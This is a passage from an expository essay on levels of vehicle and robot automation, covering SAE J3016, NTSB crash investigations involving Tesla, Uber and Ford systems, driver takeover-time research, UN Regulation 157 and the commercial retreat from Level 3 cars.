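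### Whether the alternatives produce better systems

The best-known test of coactive design was a robotics competition in 2013. DARPA, a US defence research agency, asked teams to operate a simulated humanoid robot remotely. The robot had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and open a valve, and drive a car. Every signal was delayed by at least half a second, and DARPA limited data flow to encourage autonomous solutions. IHMC's team used coactive design and accepted that it would have to send more data. It came first among 26 teams, scoring 52 of 60 possible points to the runner-up's 39.

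The winning team's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. Johnson and colleagues attribute the win to the team's ability to recover from mishaps, and their account of the hose task gives some support for this.

The team had first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of commands and replaying it. The robot couldn't verify its own grasp, and the replay gave the operator no chance to do so. After many failures, the team let the operator go through the sequence step by step. An error still meant starting over, so the team added ways to change, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs of the competition, the operator used 50 such sequences. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight.

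The runs also showed why backup methods matter. The operator gave 99 percent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1 percent by controlling the joints individually. The team judged that it would have failed three of the five runs without joint control, which a designer would have removed if they had looked only at how often the operator used each method.

This evidence does not separate the method's effect from other possible causes. IHMC may have had better programmers or a better walking algorithm, on which it spent a great deal of effort. Johnson and colleagues reported their own success, and they concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their procedure. The changes to the hose sequence come closer to a comparison because the team and the robot stayed the same, but the team was gaining experience throughout.

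The competition also didn't test the problem that worried Bainbridge, because each attempt lasted at most 30 minutes and the operator was busy and expected trouble. Interdependence analysis can ensure that the raw readings are on the screen, but an operator who has approved correct valve choices for years may no longer look at them.

There is even less evidence for the other proposals. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, repeated the recommendation to adopt the Defense Science Board's framework, which shows official interest but doesn't show that the framework led to better drones. The cameras and lifts Shneiderman cites are successful products, but he selected them to illustrate his axes, and their designers didn't need the axes to build them.

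A direct comparison would give similar design teams the same machine and the same task. Half would work from a scale with the usual advice on displays and workload, and half would use interdependence analysis. People who hadn't designed the systems would then operate them through failures that neither group had foreseen. Without such a trial, nobody can say how much interdependence analysis improves a finished system on average. A designer can still use it to check a particular system for omissions, such as an approval screen that offers no way to choose valve B.

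## The driving scale and its second level (2012–2026)

While researchers argued over whether to abandon levels of automation, engineers and regulators adopted new ones for cars. In 2012 the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) defined five levels, from "driver only" to full automation. At the top level, the system would detect when it was reaching its limits and bring the car to a safe state without help. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own five levels in 2013. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the vehicle industry, followed in January 2014 with document J3016, which largely adopted the German scheme and added a sixth level at the top.

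The highest German level became SAE Level 4, at which the car does all the driving but only under certain conditions. Level 5 removes those conditions, so the car has to cope wherever a human driver could. Gabriel Seiberth, a manager at the engineering company EDAG, describes Level 5 as the logical upper limit of the taxonomy in Auto.cz's *Autonomní řízení úrovně 5 je utopie, víme to od začátku, říká inženýr*. Several companies made Level 5 their goal, but he says that nobody meant it as something for carmakers to develop, and he considers it technically impossible.

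SAE revised the document in 2016, 2018 and 2021, the last time jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. According to Mobility Engineering's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* (2021), the latest revision mainly clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. The six levels stayed the same. A standards retailer's catalogue still lists the April 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) as current.

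### How a feature gets its level

J3016 assigns a level to the driving feature in use at a given moment, so one car can move between levels during a trip. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives the example of a Tesla in which adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, and automatic steering are each Level 1 features. The car is at Level 2 when both are on and at Level 0 when both are off. J3016 thus avoids one fault that the Defense Science Board found in the military scales, which gave a whole vehicle a single level.

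SAE's name for the work being divided is the dynamic driving task. It covers everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including watching for hazards and responding to them. The definitions amount to a chain of questions:

1. Does the feature do part of this task continuously? If not, the car is at Level 0 (no driving automation).
2. Does it steer, control speed, or both? If it does only one, it is at Level 1 (driver assistance).
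3. If it does both, who watches the road and responds to events? If the driver does, it is at Level 2 (partial driving automation).
4. If the system watches the road, who takes over when it fails or reaches its limits? If a person must, it is at Level 3 (conditional driving automation).
5. If the system is its own fallback, does it work only in a limited operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for? If so, it is at Level 4 (high driving automation). If not, it is at Level 5 (full driving automation).

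The driving scale is more orderly than the ten-step list of 1978, because at each step the system keeps the duties it already had and either takes on another or loses a restriction. The driving scale leaves out most of what the 1978 list covered after the decision, such as whether the system reports what it has done.

The first question excludes automatic emergency braking, which SAE International doesn't count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment in a dangerous situation. A car that a person steers and brakes is therefore at Level 0 even if it will stop itself before a collision. Fitts and colleagues preferred much the same arrangement in 1951, but the driving scale doesn't give it a separate level.

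A feature's level reflects what its maker intends it to do. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes the 2018 edition of the SAE scale, in which levels are "assigned, rather than measured". SAE defines the person's role in the same way, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

A level therefore specifies who is supposed to watch the road. Like the ten-step list, it doesn't measure how well a feature drives. A feature that could drive for a year without a mistake would still be Level 2 as long as its maker required the driver to supervise it.

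### The driver's job at Level 2

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver does the rest. The SAE definition requires the driver to supervise the system at all times, decide when to switch it on or off, and take over immediately whenever necessary. The driver can't wait for a takeover request, because the system may fail without detecting a problem.

Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, call this a textbook case of leftover allocation. Bainbridge had criticised this practice of leaving people whatever designers can't automate. Canellas and Haga illustrate the problem with an imagined two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions. You know only that your teammate may at some point be unable to finish, that you will get no warning, and that any failure will be entirely your fault.

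They also object to making the driver decide when the system is suitable. A driver can see rain or a sharp bend, but can't see how the software interprets a worn lane marking. The driver would need to know a good deal about how the system works to judge whether it can handle the next mile.

SAE answers in the standard itself that the document "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". The levels give engineers a common vocabulary, and a carmaker can build a Level 2 system with or without a camera that watches the driver. Sheridan had said much the same about the 1978 list. But according to Canellas and Haga, in 2018 he also singled out NHTSA's categories for cars as levels that didn't suit their setting.

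That answer describes the SAE document correctly but omits some of its effects. NHTSA has adopted the SAE levels in all its publications and regulatory actions. When Canellas and Haga wrote, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. Carmakers therefore had a practical reason to leave monitoring to the driver, whether or not SAE intended to give them one.

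Other critics object to the shape of the scale. Six numbered levels ending in "full" automation suggest that progress means moving up the scale, and that each level is both harder and better than the one before. The 2018 edition describes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal, and disclaims any ranking by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. That is only partly convincing, because the levels do have an order, with the system taking on more duties at Level 3 than at Level 2. But it doesn't follow that a Level 3 car is safer or more useful, or that a maker has to build one before attempting Level 4.

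These critics would rather makers described the conditions in which a system works. A slow shuttle on its own track at an airport and a taxi on city streets can both be Level 4, though they have little else in common. A city would learn much more from a description of the roads, the infrastructure and the expected behaviour of other people than from the level number. The number is still needed, because a person in the driving seat has to know whether to watch the road.

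Police and other drivers may want to know that too. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed optional cyan lamps to show that an automated system is driving (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). The lamps would turn off as soon as a person was expected to take over the monitoring, which rules out most of today's driver-assistance systems. The proposal is a fair example of the scale's usefulness because it depends on the distinction between Level 2 and the levels above it.

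### Six seconds in Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a software engineer at Apple was on his way to work in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for its combined steering and speed control, and it had been on for almost 19 minutes. Ahead of him an exit lane split off to the left. Between the exit and the main lanes lay a widening triangle of pavement that ended at a concrete barrier. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's own data:

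| Time before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | Followed another car at about 65 mph, 83 feet behind it, with the cruise speed set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | Began to steer left towards the triangle, 560 feet from the barrier, with no sign of hands on the wheel |
| 3.9 seconds | Lost track of the car ahead, now that it was fully inside the triangle, and began to accelerate from 62 mph |
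| 0 seconds | Hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph |

The car gave no warning and didn't brake. The driver neither braked nor steered, and he died in hospital that afternoon.

The driver had a strategy game open on his phone. The phone's data traffic over the last 11.5 minutes was consistent with online play, and the game had been active during his commute on each of the four previous mornings, according to the phone's logs. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone when the car left its lane.

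He knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. Four days before the crash he wrote to a friend that it had almost made him hit the barrier again. The car's data show two earlier mornings when Autopilot steered left, apparently near the same place, and he steered back within two seconds, with his hands already on the wheel. He had therefore done the Level 2 driver's job successfully, probably at the same junction, but knowing about the fault didn't protect him on the morning of the crash, when he wasn't looking.

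The NTSB gave two probable causes. Autopilot steered into the triangle because of the limits of its vision software, and the driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on the system. The board named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

Autopilot checked for an attentive driver by sensing slight turning force on the steering wheel. On a divided highway, behind another car and above 45 mph, it gave its first visual alert after three minutes without detecting any. The fatal error unfolded in about six seconds, one-thirtieth of that time. During the final stretch on Autopilot, the system issued two visual alerts, one of which progressed to a sound. The NTSB concluded that force on the wheel is a poor measure of engagement. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

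The car's collision warning and emergency braking didn't help because their designers had built them to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions. The board also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for. Tesla's on-screen instructions told drivers not to use automatic steering where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". At this junction the line on the right side of the triangle was worn, while the one on the left was easier to see. To follow the instructions, the driver would have had to judge, at highway speed, how much wear the software could tolerate, which is the difficulty Canellas and Haga had in mind.

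Even so, the crash can't show that Autopilot was more dangerous than driving by hand. Eleven days earlier, a 2010 Toyota Prius had entered the same triangle and hit the same cushion at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The highway authorities had not replaced the crushed cushion by the time the Tesla hit it, and the NTSB found that the Tesla's driver would most likely have lived if they had.

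### A test car in Tempe

Five days before the Mountain View crash, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had designed the system to be fully automated along a mapped route, including lane changes, turns and traffic lights. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

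The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent and that braking within its limits could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when that would only soften the impact, and relied on the operator instead. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it, and the system detected the woman, misjudged her and ran out of time almost entirely within that period. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds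 before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. But it also described how Uber had removed one protection after another:

- Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving, without fully replacing them.
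- It had previously put two people in each car and then reduced the crew to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do.
- It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings.

The board blamed these decisions on a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's choice of crossing place and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

Uber's system shows how far a person's job can differ from the level intended for the machine. By SAE's rule, a system keeps the level its maker is aiming for, even if a test operator supervises it, so the level of Uber's system described a car the company hoped to have later. Some critics argue that a car that needs a backup driver can be no higher than Level 3 in practice. But Uber's operator had to watch the road, notice whatever the system got wrong and intervene without being asked, as a driver does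 at Level 2.

The case also weakens the idea that Level 2 crashes happen because buyers misunderstand what they bought. Watching the road was this operator's job, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. It had also ruled out unfamiliarity with the vehicle at Mountain View. Both people had stopped watching and started doing something else, unlike Mackworth's subjects, who lost concentration at the end of a long watch. Putting 50 warnings in an owner's manual or giving the level a clearer name would probably not have changed that.

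Afterwards, Uber put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's safety systems on. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The software makes the machine more competent, while the other changes make one person's lapse less likely to kill somebody and would still help when the new software failed to recognise something else.

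### Cameras that watch the driver

Several carmakers now monitor drivers with a camera aimed at the face instead of relying on force at the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise does this and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but it is still a Level 2 system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at night.

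In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford going about 75 mph hit a car stopped in the middle lane of a highway, killing the stopped car's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking repeatedly at its screen, probably at the navigation. A week later in Philadelphia, another Ford driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably also using her phone, hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both cars' drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before impact. In each case, the driver of another car just ahead had swerved around the obstacle.

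The camera system counted a driver as distracted only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, during which a car at 75 mph travels 550 feet. A brief glance at the road reset the timer. If half a second was enough, a driver could look away for 4.5 of every 5 seconds and never receive an alert. The system also couldn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held up in front of it.

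The NTSB told Ford to count short glances that add up over a longer period, to detect phones in the driver's line of sight, and to time its alerts so that drivers look away for as little as possible. These changes would close the gaps that the two crashes exposed, but the system might still miss a driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about something else. Such inattention is one possible cause of the decline Mackworth found.

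The reports can't show how many crashes the cameras prevent, because the board investigates only crashes. It doesn't review cases where a driver looked up at the alert and braked in time. A camera that catches most long distractions could therefore prevent many crashes, even though every crash the board investigates is one the camera didn't prevent.

Driver monitoring also can't make up for what the driver doesn't know. Ford had designed its cruise control so that above 65 mph it wouldn't slow down for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges could cause false alarms and sudden braking. But BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, the driver had to respond to a stopped car. The only backup was emergency braking, which Ford didn't expect to work at highway speed in the dark, and drivers could switch it off and still use BlueCruise.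 The owner's manual contained general warnings about the cruise control but didn't mention the 65 mph threshold.

A designer who had listed what the driver needed to observe and predict, as coactive design requires, might have noticed this. Drivers who have seen the car slow down for traffic many times will reasonably expect it to slow down for a stopped car too, unless they have been told that it may not.

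The United States has no performance standards for Level 2 systems or for driver monitoring, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The board has asked for monitoring standards since 2020, and in 2026 it again urged NHTSA to require effective monitoring in every new car with Level 2 features. Countries that apply UN vehicle rules have had a common standard, UN Regulation 171, since September 2024. It covers what it calls driver control assistance systems, which correspond roughly to Level 2. The regulation requires these systems to check that the driver is engaged and to escalate warnings if not, and it forbids makers from misleading customers about what the systems can do. Makers therefore share responsibility for keeping the driver watching, a duty that J3016 does not try to impose on them.

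American courts have also begun to divide the responsibility. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla argued that the driver knew Autopilot wasn't perfect and that the crash could only have happened because he wasn't paying attention. Canellas and Haga answered that a designer can be liable for an accident after leaving out a precaution that scientists already knew was systematically related to accidents of that kind. They thought nearly 70 years of research on monitoring met this test. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone. It awarded about $243 million against the company. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a maker can be held liable even when the driver admits he wasn't paying attention.

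### Whether Level 2 reduces crashes

A system with these faults could still save lives if it prevented more crashes than it caused. It doesn't get tired or drunk. Seiberth argues that automating more of the driving probably improves safety, although he concedes that people come to rely on the automation and can't turn their attention back to the road fast enough.

The most direct evidence in the NTSB's 2026 report is a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The institute compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 features with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance systems, such as emergency braking. After controlling for factors such as headlights and visibility, it found that the cars with Level 2 did not have a lower crash rate. The institute concluded that Level 2 is mainly a convenience.

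The comparison covered cars from 2013 to 2019, so it can't show how newer systems perform. It also compared cars with and without the feature, regardless of how often drivers used it, and a feature that drivers seldom switch on will hardly change the crash rate. The lack of a measured benefit also doesn't show that the feature causes harm.

Crash counts are of limited use for comparing Level 2 systems. Since July 2021 NHTSA has required makers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other makers had reported fewer than 10 each. But Tesla learned of most of its cases because its cars transmit data automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators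 contacted it. The counts therefore partly reflect how well each company finds out about its own crashes. They also don't account for how many miles people drove with each system on.

After a crash, it can be unclear whether the automation was on. In October 2026 a Tesla killed a pedestrian on a California highway at about 2:35 a.m. According to Walford, the driver said the car was in "Full Self-Driving" mode, and the dashcam record indicates that the car braked and steered away before the impact. The police had not yet extracted the data that would confirm whether the system was on. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that the government define what such systems must record. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to extend its recording rules to partial automation.

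The case for emergency braking is much stronger. The NTSB cites several studies in which collision warnings and automatic braking reduced the number or severity of crashes, but considers the benefit of adding automatic steering uncertain. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, day or night. To pass at that top speed, a car that brakes hard has to start about 146 feet before the obstacle. The NTSB calculated that if the Ford in San Antonio had braked equally hard from the same distance, it would still have hit the stopped car, but at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to one study of rear-end crashes, that difference would reduce the risk of a serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

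## Level 3 and the problem of handing back control (2013–2026)

At Level 3, unlike Level 2, the driver may look away and do something else, but must take back control when the car signals. The driver may play a game, for example, as long as local law permits it.

Level 3 removes the need to watch a machine that hardly ever fails, a task people do badly. But the car may then have to hand control to someone who hasn't looked at the traffic for half an hour. In a 2026 Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, described the engineering problem as getting the car to detect that it needs a person, warn them, and keep driving until they take over.

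A system that drives well may still be bad at detecting its own limits. Uber's test car in Tempe misjudged the pedestrian until about a second before impact, so a takeover request from that car would have come far too late. If a Level 3 system can't reliably detect its limits, the driver must catch its mistakes unprompted, as at Level 2, but without having watched the road.

### From the request to a steady car

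Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while its driver reads a phone. Roadworks have covered the lane markings some way ahead. At that speed the car travels about 36 metres every second.

| Time after the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car has detected the missing markings and sounds a takeover request | 0 m |
| 0.7 seconds | The driver looks up | 25 m |
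| 2 seconds | The driver has put down the phone and has both hands on the wheel and a foot at the pedals | 72 m |
| 3 seconds | The driver first steers or brakes | 108 m |
| 6 seconds | The driver has checked the mirrors and knows where the other cars are | 217 m |
| 10 seconds | The driver has the car steady in the right lane at a suitable speed | 361 m |

These times are invented, but three seconds to the first action is close to the experimental average. The order can also change, as when a startled driver brakes immediately and only then finds out that a lorry is close behind.

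Experimenters can time several moments in a driver's return to control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists when the driver's eyes first move, when they reach the road, when the hands return to the wheel, and when the driver first intervenes. Most studies report the last of these as the takeover time. Many count an intervention once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, either of which a driver can do without knowing what is in the next lane.

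A driver could take over from automation in three seconds and still be driving poorly half a minute later. In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported that drivers in a simulator took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed back control. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

### What the takeover experiments found

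Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which gave them 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than that, because each average smooths out the differences within a group.

The average time people took to resume control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, and they used about a third of it.

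Many experiments compared two conditions directly. The time budget here is the time from the warning, or the first sign of trouble, until the car reaches an obstacle or the limit of what it can do.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
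| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each rest on five or fewer experiments. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a later review of 51 studies, also found shorter takeover times with alerts. But it found that heavier traffic was associated with faster takeovers, so the effect of traffic is unsettled.

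Urgency had one of the largest effects on takeover time. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average when they had eight seconds or less before a collision or were told to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. People who have time use it to check the mirrors or adjust how they are sitting. A short takeover time may therefore indicate danger, and some experiments found that hurried drivers braked or steered too hard. Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers need not aim for a low average takeover time.

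The driver's previous activity affected takeover time mainly by occupying the hands. Moving the arms from a phone to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious.

These experiments probably make takeovers look easier in some respects than they are. Most tested the same people more than once, and someone who has recently taken over knows what to expect, whereas an owner might go months without an urgent request. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. On the other hand, people in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower than they would be on a road. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

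The average also can't show how many drivers will respond too late. Earlier reviewers had suggested that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that ten seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe time budget from their data, because crashes depend on the slowest responses. If one driver in a thousand needed more than ten seconds and a fleet issued a million requests a year, drivers would respond too late to a thousand of them. A Level 3 car therefore needs a fallback for when the driver doesn't respond in time.

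### Ten seconds in the UN rules

The main international rules for such a car are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that an amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. The amendment took effect in January 2023.

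The UN term for a takeover request is a transition demand. The handover goes as follows:

1. The car issues the request as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings. Before a planned event, such as its motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop in time if the driver doesn't respond.
2. It keeps driving, and it switches off any entertainment on its built-in screens.
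3. If the driver hasn't responded within four seconds, the warning must become stronger.
4. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
5. The system then stays off until someone restarts the engine.

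After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may begin to stop immediately.

The distances grow quickly with speed. If a car travels at speed *v*, waits *t* seconds and then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it covers:

distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, about 524 metres in all. At 60 km/h the total is about 201 metres. This difference makes a slow Level 3 system much easier to build than a fast one, although a car may shorten both distances by slowing down while it waits for the driver.

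It also shows that the driver can't be the backup for every danger. Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h and recognises a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. Without braking, it would reach the lorry in 5.5 seconds, before the ten seconds are over. Under the UN rules, the car has to respond by itself and avoid any collision it can safely avoid. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it could stop in about 130 metres.

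More than half of the averages in the meta-analysis came from highly urgent situations, many with a collision less than eight seconds away. A car that meets the UN rules shouldn't depend on its driver in those cases. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what happens when a Level 3 system fails to handle an urgent situation itself than about an ordinary handover with plenty of warning.

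The car must also check that the driver could respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It warns the driver if it hasn't detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 45 seconds before the request, and the car would normally wait at least ten more seconds before starting to stop. This delay is acceptable only if the car can drive safely throughout.

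Switching off the built-in screens doesn't stop a driver from using a handheld phone, which the experiments suggest causes much more delay. The United Nations rules cover vehicle approval and leave drivers' conduct to other laws. A country could close this gap by allowing drivers to watch films on the car's own screen but not on a phone.

Stopping is also risky. If the system can't change lanes, the car stops where it is, possibly in the middle of a fast road, where another car may hit it, as in the two BlueCruise crashes. The driver can avoid this risk by taking over promptly, and may also be able to help after a severe failure, when the system may no longer be able to drive as the rules require. The driver therefore still has a safety role, even though the car can usually stop on its own.

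### Who is responsible during the handover

Vehicle approval doesn't settle who pays or faces prosecution after a crash, so Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates separate legal roles. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. A company called the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the car drives, and regulators can penalise it.

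After a takeover request, the user-in-charge keeps this protection for a transition period. When it ends, they have a driver's responsibilities again, even if they haven't responded. The period must be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with someone who doesn't take over. The government has aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

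An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car on the official list causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (updated May 2026) explains how this list relates to cars approved under the UN rules.

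The transition period gives the driver time before legal responsibility returns. If the law returned it at the first touch of the wheel, people could be held responsible before they understood the traffic. Even if the period is long, some drivers will still be steering badly when it ends.

Elsewhere the position on liability varies. S&P Global, whose mobility division analyses the car industry, wrote in April 2026 that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3. But TimesLIVE cites a 2025 article in a Fordham University law journal that calls the division of responsibility between driver and carmaker murky. UN-approved cars must store data on interactions between the system and the driver, so investigators should be able to find out which was driving.

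### The cars that went on sale

In March 2021, Honda became the first carmaker to offer Level 3 automation when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a system for traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in Nevada and California. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with Personal Pilot in the 7 Series.

According to S&P Global, the German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for most of their history worked only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h. Drivers complained that the systems often switched off. Drivers who bought one so they could work during their commute could use it mostly in slow traffic.

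The companies have since pulled back:

| Company | Decision | Stated or reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Stellantis | Shelved its AutoDrive system in 2025 | High cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand |
| Mercedes-Benz | Halted its US programme by early 2026, with an improved system planned in a few years | Low speed, restricted conditions and limited geography reduced demand |
| BMW | Dropping Personal Pilot from the updated 7 Series in 2026 | Too little demand to make a profit |

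In April 2026, S&P Global expected Mercedes to leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and EQS cars that year. A McKinsey survey cited by TimesLIVE put the cost of developing a Level 3 highway system at up to $1.5 billion, about twice the cost of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets.

Other companies are still investing. Ford plans to offer eyes-off driving on affordable electric models from 2028. General Motors plans to launch its system the same year, starting with an electric Cadillac, and Honda also has plans. China's government approved its first Level 3 cars in December 2025. But S&P Global reports that hands-free driving remains illegal there at both Level 2 and Level 3, which limits what drivers can do while the car drives itself.

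None of the companies that retreated gave crashes as the reason, so the withdrawals are evidence that the first systems were hard to sell at a profit, not that handovers had injured people. The lack of reported harm doesn't show that the systems were safe either, because so few cars used them, and mostly at low speed. If people driving by hand on the same roads had one fatal crash every 500 million kilometres, a Level 3 fleet would have to cover about 1.5 billion kilometres without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. Ten thousand cars that each drove 1,000 kilometres a year in Level 3 mode would need 150 years to cover that distance.

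The commercial reasons are partly connected to safety, though. A company that expects to pay for crashes has good reason to restrict its system to slow traffic and good weather, and those restrictions put customers off. A Level 2 system can work in many more places partly because its maker leaves the responsibility with the driver. BMW's newer driver-assistance system permits hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, but the driver has to watch the road. S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 systems like this to spread much faster than Level 3 between 2026 and 2030.

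Many carmakers that leave Level 3 are putting the money into hands-free systems that the driver must supervise, which are also in the middle of the scale. The crash investigations provide much more direct evidence of danger for these systems than for Level 3.

### Skipping the level

Google decided against the middle levels before any of these cars went on sale. In 2012 and 2013 it let employees outside the development team use cars that could drive themselves on highways, provided they watched the road. Cameras in the cars showed that some employees soon stopped paying attention. One, travelling at about 65 mph, turned round to look for a laptop in the back so he could charge his phone. Google gave up on a highway assistant and set out to build a car that needed no driver. That project became Waymo, which now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

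The employees in Google's trial were doing a Level 2 driver's job, so their lapses are direct evidence against relying on drivers to supervise. The lapses are weaker evidence against Level 3, where the driver may look away and the car has to give notice. The case against Level 3 depends on the car being unable to give enough notice or on people not responding to it properly, and the trial didn't measure either.

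John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, instead makes a commercial case against Level 3. He told Reuters that carmakers and customers who have tried it are finding "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". Smith would prefer regulators to encourage Level 4 systems that work in enough conditions to be useful. A passenger in a Level 4 car can sleep because the car doesn't need anyone to respond to a request to take over.

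If a company skips Level 3, its customers have to drive by hand or use Level 2 until it can build a Level 4 car. Skipping Level 3 also doesn't remove every handover from private cars. A Level 4 car that works only on motorways still has to return control at the exit if its owner wants to drive home. Unlike a Level 3 car, it can park somewhere safe and wait for the driver, for ten minutes if necessary.

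### Improving the handover

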